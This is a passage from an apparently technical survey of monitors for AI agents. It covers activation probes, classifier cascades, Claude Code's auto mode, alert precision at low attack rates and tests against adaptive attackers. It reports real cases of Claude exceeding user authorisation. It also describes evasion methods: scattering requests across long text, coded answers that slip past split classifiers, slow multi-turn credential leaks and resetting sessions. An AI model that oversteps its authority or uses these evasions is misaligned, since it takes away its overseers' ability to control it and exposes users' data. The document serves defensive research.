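where $z_{\ell j}$ is the value of feature $j$, $\mu_{\ell j}$ and $\sigma_{\ell j}^2$ are its mean and variance on the harmless prompts, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero. A network with fewer than 10,000 parameters converts the deviations into a verdict. The table compares the probe with detectors that read the output of the same model, Qwen-7B, in single-turn tests.

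| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.73 | 8% |
| Approximate match | 0.80 | 11% |
| Llama Guard | 0.85 | 18% |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.90 | 9% |
| Activation probe | 0.998 | 1.5% |

The probe stayed accurate on forms of encoding missing from its training data, while several of the text detectors got worse. But the researchers knew where the credentials were and chose the reading positions accordingly. They describe the figures as controlled laboratory results and call for independent replication.

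On a broader mixture of single-turn attacks, the probe alone caught 88% with a 1.5% false-positive rate. All three parts together caught 94% with a 1.8% rate and added 16 milliseconds. Without the probe, the system caught 71%, and a simple honeytoken search caught 30% with no false alarms. The paper doesn't explain the gap between 30% and 71%. The leakage score seems an unlikely explanation, since a single turn can add at most 4.09 bits to it.

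The test of slow leaks was much smaller, with 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns each. In four to eight turns of each conversation, the attacker tried to extract a little of a secret. With a budget of 10 bits, the leakage score caught 90% of the attacks, at turn 9 on average. Llama Guard, applied to each turn separately, caught 12%, the honeytoken baseline caught 6%, and exact matching caught none.

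The result is promising, but with 50 conversations the 95% confidence interval for the 90% figure runs from about 79% to 96%. The researchers also wrote the test themselves. They report no false blocks, but since every conversation contained an attack, it isn't clear how much harmless conversation that figure covers. In the attacks the score missed, the leaking turns came early and stopped before the total reached the budget. Each turn adds at most 4.09 bits, so it takes at least three leaking turns to reach a 10-bit budget.

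The probe also requires access to the model's activations, so a company that rents a closed model can't use it unless the provider runs it. Chauhan and Revankar didn't test whether a probe trained on one model works on another. A related study, *MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), suggests it might not. Its monitor, which also reads activations, detected covert encoding with an AUROC of 0.918 on 126 scenarios, while detection from the output alone was close to chance at 0.518. But when the agent had a harmless reason to encode data, the false-positive rate ranged from 0% on Qwen-7B to 100% on Phi-3.5, so an operator would have to test the method again for every model.

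The leakage score covers one conversation at a time, so an attacker could reset it by starting a new session unless the operator stored the total and linked the sessions. The most serious gap for agents is that the prototype doesn't check tool arguments for credentials, so it would miss a leak like the one in the office example. Chauhan and Revankar recommend running the honeytoken search and the leakage score on each tool call before it executes, but they haven't tested this.

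## Running monitors on live traffic

If a monitor checks each tool call before it executes, the agent has to wait. On live traffic this happens many times a day, nearly always during harmless work. Checking afterwards avoids the delay, but it can't retrieve a salary file that has already left the company. Operators therefore look for checks that are fast enough to run in advance, often by using a fast monitor on everything and a slower one only on what looks suspicious.

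### What each check costs

Pramod and colleagues write the cost of monitoring one trace as

$$\text{Cost} = \kappa_{\text{in}} \sum_{t \in C} v_t \;+\; \kappa_{\text{out}}\, N_s \sum_{t \in C} o_t,$$

where $C$ is the set of messages the monitor judges, $v_t$ is the number of tokens it reads at message $t$, $o_t$ is the number it writes, and $N_s$ is the number of ratings it averages. The two $\kappa$ terms are prices per token. The first sum grows quickly when a monitor rereads the conversation, as in the earlier 16-message example, where it reached 34,816 tokens. The second sum can matter just as much. If the monitor wrote 200 tokens per rating and averaged five ratings, it would write 16,000 tokens, which usually cost more each than the ones it reads.

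Delay can be a bigger obstacle than price. *The Agent Knew* (2026) timed a monitor that reasons at length before each verdict. Each call took 33 seconds, while the three agents it monitored took about 6, 9 and 30 seconds for their own turns. An agent that made 20 tool calls would spend 11 minutes waiting for the monitor. *StateMirror* (2026) found median delays of 14.5 to 17.7 seconds for language-model judges, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for its own check, which inspects the agent's workspace directly. It tested for mistaken tool calls, not attacks, but the difference in speed suggests that operators should use a simple lookup instead of a language model wherever a lookup is enough.

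### Blocking, asking or alerting

In the office example, a monitor that suspects the outgoing email could block it, show it to the employee and ask for confirmation, or let it through and alert the security team. Only the first two can prevent the leak. An alert is still useful when the company can make the stolen data worthless. The company can cancel a leaked password, perhaps before the thief uses it, but it has no similar remedy for a leaked salary or diagnosis.

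Asking the user to approve an agent's actions is an unreliable safeguard because people soon stop reading the questions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Once per session, a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Auto mode, a monitor that replaces most permission prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

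The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic was promoting auto mode. The result does fit the company's observation that users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use, although most of those prompts are presumably safe. People caught only six commands that auto mode let through, so adding human approval to auto mode would have helped very little. Willison points out that auto mode would still have missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

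People may pay more attention when decisions are rarer and larger. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, although they may do so more often because a plan is poor than because it is dangerous. To keep human checks useful, operators should probably reserve them for a few consequential actions.

### How a cascade saves money

A cascade applies two monitors in sequence.

1. A cheap monitor scores every request.
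2. If the score is below a threshold, the request goes through and the expensive monitor never reads it.
3. If the score reaches the threshold, the expensive monitor reads the same material.
4. The expensive monitor's verdict, sometimes combined with the first score, decides whether to block the request.

If the first monitor costs $c_1$, the second costs $c_2$, and the first escalates a share $e$ of requests, the average cost is

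$$c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

If the first monitor uses 1 unit of compute per request and the second uses 100, escalating 1% of traffic takes an average of $1 + 0.01 \times 100 = 2$ units per request, compared with 100 for sending everything to the second monitor. Escalating 10% raises the average to 11 units, 10 of which go to the second monitor. Past a certain point, then, reducing the first monitor's compute saves less than making it escalate less traffic.

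Recall also depends on both monitors. If the first escalates 80 of 100 attacks and the second flags 95% of those, the cascade catches 76. A perfect second monitor would raise this only to 80, because the other 20 attacks never reach it. Operators therefore set the first threshold low. A false alarm at that stage uses some computation, but it doesn't interrupt anyone unless the second monitor also flags it.

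### Judging a response together with its prompt

Anthropic uses a cascade to stop its models from helping people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The original design, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for prompts and another for responses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how attackers exploited this separation. Some scattered a harmful request across a long, innocent-looking text. Others had the model answer in coded language that made sense only to someone who had read the prompt.

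The researchers replaced the prompt classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then the model's answer as it is written. It judges each new batch of tokens in the context of everything before it, so it can connect the coded answer to the request. In tests, paid attackers found two serious weaknesses in this system in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. But the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run, so the researchers turned to cascades.

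| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The figure of 3.5 measures the final system's compute relative to the older classifiers, not relative to Claude. In the first cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger classifier and escalated roughly 10% of traffic to the larger one. If the small classifier uses 1 unit, the average is $1 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.3$ units. The cascade accounts for only part of the drop from 150 to 27.8, because the researchers had already cut compute by a factor of three by updating the larger classifier and its software.

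The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of Claude's own activations. Claude already computes these activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the system averages $0.055 \times 3 \approx 0.17$ units, about an eighth of the previous 1.3. This matches the saving Cunningham and colleagues report.

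To keep the probe from raising false alarms at every unusual token, the researchers averaged its scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training and gave most weight to the parts of a text where it was most confident of harm. For escalated exchanges, the system combines the probe's score with the classifier's, giving the probe 55% of the weight. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

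The refusal rate comes from a month of scoring real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. At 0.05%, the system would refuse about one query in 2,000. The paper compares this with the 0.38% published for the 2025 system, but in its table the older design refused only 0.073%. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one, so the final system's main improvement over them was that it used less compute. Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. That is encouraging, but a single case is too few to show that the final system is more robust than the others.

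### Probes on long prompts and conversations

Probes are harder to use on Gemini because it accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest kind scores every token and averages the scores. If someone puts a 200-token request into 900,000 tokens of code, the request makes up about 0.02% of the tokens, so it barely changes the average.

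The researchers' preferred probe looks at ten tokens at a time. In simplified form, its score is

$$\max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is a learned weight for how much that token matters. Taking the highest-scoring stretch keeps harmless text elsewhere from diluting the signal. The risk is that a longer prompt offers more chances for a high score by accident, and one probe that took the maximum over single tokens flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Averaging within a short window reduces this problem.

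| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Harmless multi-turn security chats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99% | 63% | 0.5% | 8% |
| Attention probe | 88% | 36% | 0% | 3% |
| Preferred probe | 3% | 26% | 1.2% | 11% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 2% | 5% | 14% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6% | 14% | 0.7% | 20% |

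The preferred probe largely handles long prompts, although the researchers trained it only on short ones. Training an attention probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much. The preferred probe still misses about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, and the only probe in the table that misses few of them also flags most harmless conversations about security. Decomposition attacks would probably be even harder to detect, because they may never become openly malicious, whereas these attacks do by the end. The figures in the last column are also rough, since the percentages suggest a test set of only about 61 conversations.

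Kramár and colleagues combined the probe with a language model in a slightly different cascade. Requests with very low probe scores pass and those with very high scores count as attacks, so the language model reads only the ones in between. The combination with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The difference in accuracy may be small, given the uncertainty in the estimates, but the saving is clear. The researchers say their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini, but their figures come from test sets and don't show how the deployed probes perform.

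Anthropic's and Google's systems look for harmful requests and answers, not data theft in particular. The email that carries the salary file contains no request for a weapon or a cyberattack, and Google's probes read only the input. The credential probe described earlier applies a similar technique to leaks, but the evidence for it comes from laboratory tests.

### A cascade for tool calls

Claude Code's auto mode is closer to the office problem because it checks actions, including attempts to send data out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it reduces the number of checks. Tools that only read or search and edits to files inside the user's project run unchecked. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services go to a classifier. If the office assistant worked this way, it could open the salary file unchecked but would have to wait for a check before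 emailing it.

Like AlignmentCheck, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool outputs. It also doesn't read the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to sway its decision. In the first stage, the classifier outputs only a yes or no on whether to block, and it is instructed to err towards blocking. If the output is yes, it reads the same material again and reasons before deciding. This second stage can reuse most of the computation from the first.

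| Stage | False-positive rate on 10,000 real tool calls | Missed among 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 810 of 850 false alarms. It also released 39 of the 982 theft attempts that the first stage had caught, in addition to the 18 that the first stage had missed. Anthropic accepted more missed thefts in return for far fewer interruptions. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

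At a 0.4% false-positive rate, a session with 100 checked calls would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false block, if the errors were independent. When auto mode blocks a call, it therefore keeps the session running, gives the agent the reason, and lets it look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the software turns to the user, or ends the run if no user is present. The limit matters because each retry also gives a hijacked agent another chance. In a different system, *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) found that halting was the most reliable response but also had the greatest drawbacks. Withholding kept attack success to at most 9%.

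Some of the other evidence for auto mode is weaker than it looks. Anthropic commissioned a test in which none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against its newer models with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks switched off, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. Anthropic also found that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work. At one customer, about 10% of sessions included a blocked action. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode works without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't separate correct blocks from false alarms.

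### Baselines and what to do after an alert

Companies can also watch for departures from an agent's normal behaviour. In guidance from AWS and SANS, reported by Help Net Security, specialists advise starting with the highest-risk agents and recording at least 30 days of activity before tuning any detection rules. They recommend tracking traffic, the order of API calls (requests to other software) and how often the agent uses each resource. Models of human behaviour are a poor substitute for this record, since a coding agent that runs many processes at once can look like an intruder.

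In an invented baseline, the office assistant sends 600 emails in a month, 12 of them to new addresses and none with a payroll attachment. The operator could then have the software hold any payroll file addressed to a new recipient and raise an alert if the assistant writes to five new addresses in a day. However, that month would not include the annual pay review, so legitimate work could trigger the first rule. If an attack were already under way, the baseline would include its activity.

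AWS's *Agentic security* recommends "living baselines" that adapt as the agent changes. These would reduce false alarms after an update, but a patient attacker could gradually shift what counts as normal. AWS says GuardDuty already provides such monitoring, but the post gives no detection or false-positive rates. The 30-day period is also practitioners' advice, and no published test compares it with shorter or longer periods.

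The highest-risk agents also keep running during those 30 days. The specialists address this by denying tool calls by default, as described earlier, which needs no baseline. For the office assistant, a rule against sending payroll files outside the company would work from the first day.

When an alert does come, the guidance calls for four kinds of containment at once:

- revoke the agent's credentials and suspend its sessions
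- block outgoing traffic
- disable its tools and preserve its current state
- restrict access to data and record more detail

Revoking credentials matters because an attacker who has copied them can continue the attack without the agent. Blocking traffic can stop more files from leaving but can't retrieve those already sent. An automatic "circuit breaker" suspends the agent when it crosses a set limit, since an agent can take many more actions while someone reads the alert. The specialists also want every prompt, tool call and response stored where nobody can alter them, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

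A false alarm that triggers all four measures would stop all of the employee's work. AWS therefore recommends automating only the responses that are safe to automate and leaving the rest to people. The specialists would send every high-impact action to a person, whatever the monitor's confidence. The experiment with Claude Code's testers suggests that human review will help only if requests for it are rare enough that people read them.

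## What detection rates mean when attacks are rare and tools are new

People will keep reading a monitor's alerts only if enough of them are real. The share that are real depends on how common attacks are as well as on how good the monitor is. Published tests usually contain a far higher proportion of attacks than a company would see, and they rarely include tools that are new to the monitor. A monitor with an excellent test score can therefore raise mostly false alarms in use.

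### From recall to precision

Suppose a company's assistant runs $N$ sessions and the base rate, the share that are attacks, is $p$. A monitor with recall $R$ flags $pRN$ of the $pN$ attacks. With a false-positive rate of $F$, it also flags $(1-p)FN$ of the $(1-p)N$ harmless sessions. Precision is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts, so $N$ cancels:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}.$$

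The table applies this formula to one monitor with $R = 0.80$ and $F = 0.20$.

| Per 1,000 sessions | Balanced benchmark ($p = 0.50$) | Company ($p = 0.02$) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 500 | 20 |
| Attacks flagged | 400 | 16 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 100 | 196 |
| Precision | 80% | 7.5% |
| F1 score | 0.80 | 0.14 |

On the benchmark, four in five alerts are real attacks. At the company, analysts would have to read 212 alerts to find 16 attacks, with about 12 false alerts for each real one.

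Catching every attack would raise the monitor's precision at the company only to 9.3%, while cutting its false-positive rate to 2% would raise precision to 45%. For at least half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate $F$ can be at most $pR/(1-p)$, which is 1.6% here. Pramod and colleagues allowed a much higher rate, up to 10%. At that limit, their action monitor caught 94% of decomposition attacks, which would mean a precision of about 16% if 2% of sessions were attacks.

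F1 combines recall with precision, so it also changes with the base rate, which is why Pramod and colleagues avoid it. Hu and colleagues' conversation detector had a precision of 95.9% on a test set in which 42% of conversations were attacks. If only 2% were attacks, its precision would be about 40% with the same recall and false-positive rate.

AUROC has the opposite problem, because it stays the same however rare attacks become. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns defences against impersonation and fraud, shows precision varying more than tenfold with the base rate. In its example, where one interaction in a thousand is an attack, a defence that lets 99.9% of harmless interactions through has a precision of only 47.4%.

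### Eleven evaluations and a test at 2%

In October 2026, Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven studies of detectors that use agents' traces to identify compromised or abnormal agents. In test sets that contained both normal and anomalous examples, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total. None of the studies varied the share of anomalies, only four reported a measure that covers all thresholds, and six didn't test transfer to a second benchmark. The audit wasn't a systematic review, so it may have missed relevant work.

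The researchers then tested their own detectors at lower attack rates. They began with AgentDrift, whose synthetic runs come from email, banking, web, coding and medical agents. The test set had 831 attacked runs and 825 harmless ones, 225 of which resembled attacks (hard negatives). They set each trained detector's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. For AlignmentCheck, they used its own yes-or-no rule.

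| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 0.054 | 17.5 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.076 | 12.2 |
| Sequence of calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 0.238 | 3.2 |
| Words in the whole trace | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | at least 0.771 | at most 0.3 |
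| AlignmentCheck, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 | 12.8 |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.054 | 17.5 |

The first two detectors are logistic regressions, and the third is a small recurrent neural network. The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 would still send analysts 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.4%.

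Precision also depends on what the harmless runs look like. The detector that uses behaviour and tool counts flagged 11.8% of ordinary runs but 38.7% of hard negatives. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision is 0.117 if all the harmless runs are ordinary and 0.039 if they are all hard negatives. In a payroll department, where people send salary files every day, precision might be lower than the company's average.

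The word-based detector's near-perfect score is misleading. AgentDrift's generator used a different template for each kind of run, and the detector learned the templates. For instance, the token "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary training runs, 5% of attacked ones and none of the hard negatives. The step-embedding detector also uses the full text, and it probably reached its AUROC of 0.998 for much the same reason.

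### When the tools are new

A company that connects its assistant to a new calendar or payment service changes what its detectors see. Abbasi and colleagues measure this change with tool coverage,

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{test tool calls whose tool appears in the training data}}{\text{all test tool calls}}.$$

To vary coverage without changing anything else, they hid the names of randomly chosen tools from the detectors at test time.

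| Detector | AUROC at full coverage | AUROC at zero coverage | False-positive rate at full coverage | False-positive rate at zero coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Sequence of calls | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

When tools are new, the ranking of the detectors reverses completely. The simplest detector performs as well as before because it doesn't use tool names, while the detector that was best becomes the worst. The ranking changes somewhere between 78% and 48% coverage, so an operator could pick the wrong detector even if about half the tools were familiar.

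The detectors do worse on new tools mostly because of how they represent them. The sequence detector uses a placeholder for unknown tools, and training never gave that placeholder a useful value. The detector with tool counts receives all zeros, which few training runs came close to. In tests that held out a whole domain and its tools, those zeros added 1.65 to 1.90 to the detector's log-odds of an attack, which multiplies the odds by about five to seven. Because the addition is the same for every run, it pushes many harmless runs over the threshold but doesn't change how runs are ranked. The ranking gets worse because the detector learned its weights for behaviour in combination with tool counts, which no longer provide any information.

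Dropout, a simple remedy, replaces some tools with the placeholder during training. Replacing 20% of them raised the sequence detector's AUROC at zero coverage from 0.674 to 0.794 and kept its false-positive rate between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage, with no loss of accuracy on familiar tools.

Dropout doesn't solve every problem with thresholds. A detector can rank runs well in a new domain and still need a new threshold there. The step-embedding detector, which has no placeholder, ranked runs well in domains it hadn't seen, with AUROCs from 0.904 to 0.959. But at its old threshold, its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6% in three domains, and its recall fell to 35% in banking and 62% in email.

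The reversal may be smaller outside AgentDrift, whose five domains share no tools. A similar test on recorded AgentDojo runs didn't consistently reproduce the reversal between the two logistic regressions.

### Moving to another benchmark

For their last test, Abbasi and colleagues used recorded AgentDojo runs from five commercial models, of which 2,294 were hijacked and 392 were harmless. They trained each detector once on AgentDrift and once on other AgentDojo tasks.

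| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence of calls | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step embeddings | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Words in the whole trace | 0.520 | 0.996 |

All the detectors trained on AgentDrift did about as well as picking sessions at random. The one that used tool counts, for example, flagged 22.5% of hijacked runs and 22.4% of harmless ones. The right-hand column shows that a detector can catch AgentDojo's attacks if it is trained on similar data.

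Even the scores in the right-hand column overstate what the detectors learned. Five fixed attack phrases occur in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones, so searching for those phrases alone gives an AUROC of 0.998. The phrases also occur in 94.7% of the runs in which the attack failed. The word-based detector had mostly learned to recognise attacks, whether or not the agent obeyed them.

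It isn't clear why transfer failed so completely. Only 7.5% of the AgentDojo tool calls used a tool from AgentDrift's training data, but the benchmarks also differ in their attacks, labels and methods of producing runs. The study covers only one pair of benchmarks in one direction. Trained detectors may transfer in other cases, but a company would be unwise to assume that one will.

AlignmentCheck, which prompts a language model to compare actions with the user's task, needed no training on either benchmark and did transfer. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a commercial one, but the false-alert rates differed much more. With the open model, AlignmentCheck flagged 90.0% of hijacked runs and 17.3% of harmless ones. At a 2% attack rate, that gives a precision of 0.096, or about nine false alerts for each true one. With the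 commercial model, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked runs and 3.8% of harmless ones, which gives a precision of 0.320 at the same attack rate, or about two false alerts for each true one.

That would be a manageable workload for many companies, but the estimate is based on only about 15 false alarms, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.203 to 0.591. The same model and prompt reached only 0.054 on AgentDrift. Meta had also evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo before releasing it, so the higher figure may be inflated.

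Abbasi and colleagues end with seven recommendations for people who evaluate such detectors:

1. Alongside AUROC, report precision at a fixed threshold and averaged over all thresholds, at stated attack rates such as 1% to 10%.
2. Describe the harmless cases behind each precision figure, and give the false-positive rate for each kind and the recall for each attack pattern.
3. Report tool coverage, and include a test with many new tools.
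4. Set thresholds without test data, and use dropout for detectors that rely on tool names if new tools may appear.
5. Include a simple word-based detector to show how much surface wording gives away, and vary any cue that an attacker controls.
6. When a detector moves to a new benchmark, also train it on that benchmark for comparison.
7. Test released monitors in the same way, with their default decision rule.

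They also advise security teams to check a detector's threshold on their own traffic before trusting its alerts. A team without labelled attacks can still adjust the threshold to get a tolerable number of alerts, but this doesn't make the detector better at ranking attacks above benign traffic. When the researchers adjusted the threshold this way in unfamiliar domains, the sequence detector's recall at a 2% attack rate fell to between 12% and 27%.

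### Why published rates can't be ranked

A monitor with 95% recall in one paper may be worse than one with 80% recall in another, because researchers count different things. As an invented example, suppose a monitor flags 10% of an attacker's requests and 0.5% of harmless ones, and that its flags are independent.

| What counts as one case | Attacks flagged | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
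| One request | 10% | 0.5% |
| A conversation of ten requests | 65% | 4.9% |
| A campaign of five such conversations, compared with single harmless conversations | 99.5% | 4.9% |

The monitor is the same in every row. The last row mixes units, as Brown and colleagues do when they count a campaign as caught after one refused request but measure false alarms per conversation. That is reasonable for their purpose, which is to stop campaigns. But an operator can't put the two rates into the precision formula, because $p$, $R$ and $F$ must all refer to the same kind of case.

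Detection rates also depend on how thresholds are chosen. When Pramod and colleagues set thresholds on separate data instead of choosing the best ones on the test data, the share of decomposition attacks first flagged inside the harm window fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

Studies also differ in when a flag must come to count as a detection. Abbasi and colleagues score each session after it ends, so their recall includes attacks flagged too late to stop. The DecomposedHarm benchmark counts any flag at or before the labelled subtask, however early. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measured how much timing matters in runs where coding agents did something harmful outside their task, such as sending out credentials. It counted how many of the detected runs were first flagged between the first harmful step and three steps later.

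A monitor with 847 text patterns had 86% recall, but only 23% of its detections fell within the period counted as timely, about the same as picking steps at random (24%). On average, it flagged attacks five steps before anything harmful happened. A language-model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, had 95% recall, and 89% of its detections were timely. Multiplying the two figures for each monitor shows that the patterns gave timely detections for about 20% of all attacks and the judge for about 85%. Felicia and colleagues conclude that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuitable for live oversight. Tests of two rule-based systems on one synthetic benchmark are too narrow to support that conclusion, but this set of patterns was useless, since it also flagged 78% of harmless runs.

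Precision can be uncertain even for a stated base rate. At an attack rate of 8.1%, the judge's precision is 60%. Its false-positive rate comes from six false alarms in 108 harmless runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 12%. Across that interval, precision ranges from about 42% to 77%.

### How common attacks are

The base rates in these calculations are mostly assumptions. The 8.1% in *StepShield* is the share of attacks built into its test set. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting misbehaviour before it happens, uses 8% because that was roughly the share of malicious user queries in earlier studies of deployed chat systems. The paper acknowledges that this is only a proxy for how often models behave harmfully. The 1% to 10% range in the AgentDrift tests is no better grounded, since the number of test runs determined its lower end.

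The evidence on planted text is better. In April 2026, Google reported a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. Google used simple text patterns to find candidate pages and Gemini to classify the purpose of the suspicious text, then had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often research papers or articles about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, requests to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI systems away from a site. Only a few were meant to steal data, and those were crude.

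The 32% rise between November 2025 and February 2026 applies to the malicious category. Google doesn't report how many pages that category contained or what share of all pages had injections, so the figure shows a trend but not a base rate. The archive also leaves out most social media, and the search covered no private email.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 archive and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. More than half of the matches from their text patterns were false. Their search would also have missed injections with unusual wording, so the true number is probably higher.

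At that base rate, a monitor that caught every injection and flagged only one harmless page in a thousand would raise about 124 false alerts for each true one. Here too, how common a template looks depends on whether one counts pages or sites. One template appeared on 1,463 pages at two sites, while another appeared on 1,019 pages at 1,018 sites.

Planted text is also far more common than a successful attack. When Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing injected instructions, the models followed the instructions in at most 8% of trials with plain text and in 0.2% to 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. Thousands of the instructions were meant to protect a site's content or identify bots, not to attack the reader. But the trials involved only summaries of public pages. A criminal targeting one company's assistant may take much more care, and the company's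 agent can do more damage than a summariser.

A monitor's precision depends on which of these events counts as an attack. Suppose an agent encounters planted instructions in 2% of its sessions and obeys them in one in 20 of those. These rates are invented, but the flag rates below were measured for AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AgentDojo.

| Type of session | Sessions (of 100,000) | Share flagged | Alerts |
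|---|---|---|---|
| Agent obeys the planted text | 100 | 88.3% | 88 |
| Agent resists it | 1,900 | 6.3% | 120 |
| No planted text | 98,000 | 3.8% | 3,724 |

Precision is therefore about 2.2% if only successful attacks count, and 5.3% if failed attempts count too.

An operator can improve precision by choosing where to look for attacks. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. Suppose 2% of all sessions are attacks, the agent sends data to a new address in 10% of sessions, and all the attacks are in that 10%. Attacks then make up 20% of the sessions in that group, and the monitor from the first table, with 80% recall and a 20% false-positive rate, would have a precision of 50% there instead of 7.5%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because harmless sessions in that group look more like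 attacks than other harmless sessions do. If the false-positive rate rose to 38.7%, the rate that one AgentDrift detector had on hard negatives, precision would be 34%.

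## Testing monitors against attackers who adapt

If a company checks only the sessions in which its assistant writes to a new address, attackers have a reason to use one it has written to before. Precision calculations leave this out because they are based on the assumption that attackers behave the same whatever the monitor does. An adaptive attacker observes how a defence responds and changes the attack accordingly. Monitors usually do much worse against adaptive attackers than on fixed lists of attacks, although most of the tests that show this give the attacker advantages that a real one would lack.

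### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

Recall on a test set estimates the chance that a monitor catches an attack drawn at random from that set. But attackers who learn from failures drop the versions that the monitor catches and build on those it misses, so most of their later attempts are of kinds it misses, even if those kinds were rare in the test set. A monitor with 99% recall could be as easy to beat as one with 95% if both miss the same simple change. The attacks in a test set are also usually older than the monitor, and its developers may have trained it on similar ones.

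Many studies of detectors still use only fixed attacks. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, the attacker uses six fixed types of attack and gets no feedback. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors that read a model's internal states, uses published jailbreak prompts and explicitly excludes attackers who optimise against the detector. Such tests can reveal a weak detector, since one that misses well-known attacks is unlikely to do better against new ones, but they can't show that a detector will withstand attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past twelve published defences, most of which had let almost no attacks through in their original evaluations.

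### What a fair test has to state

The result of an adaptive test depends on what the tester allows the attacker to know and do, so a success rate means little without a description of those conditions.

A test can vary what the attacker knows about the target separately from what it knows about the defences. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) tell their automated attacker what the user has asked the agent to do, but not which defences are running. A test can also explain the defences while hiding details of the agent. Nasr and colleagues follow the usual assumption in computer security that the attacker knows how the system works, so that a defence doesn't depend on its design staying secret.

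The feedback an attacker gets can range from nothing to the monitor's exact score. If rewriting an attack lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.7 but the monitor still blocks it, an attacker who sees scores knows that the change helped, while one who sees only "blocked" can't tell. An attacker who emails an office assistant to get a salary file may receive no feedback at all unless the file arrives.

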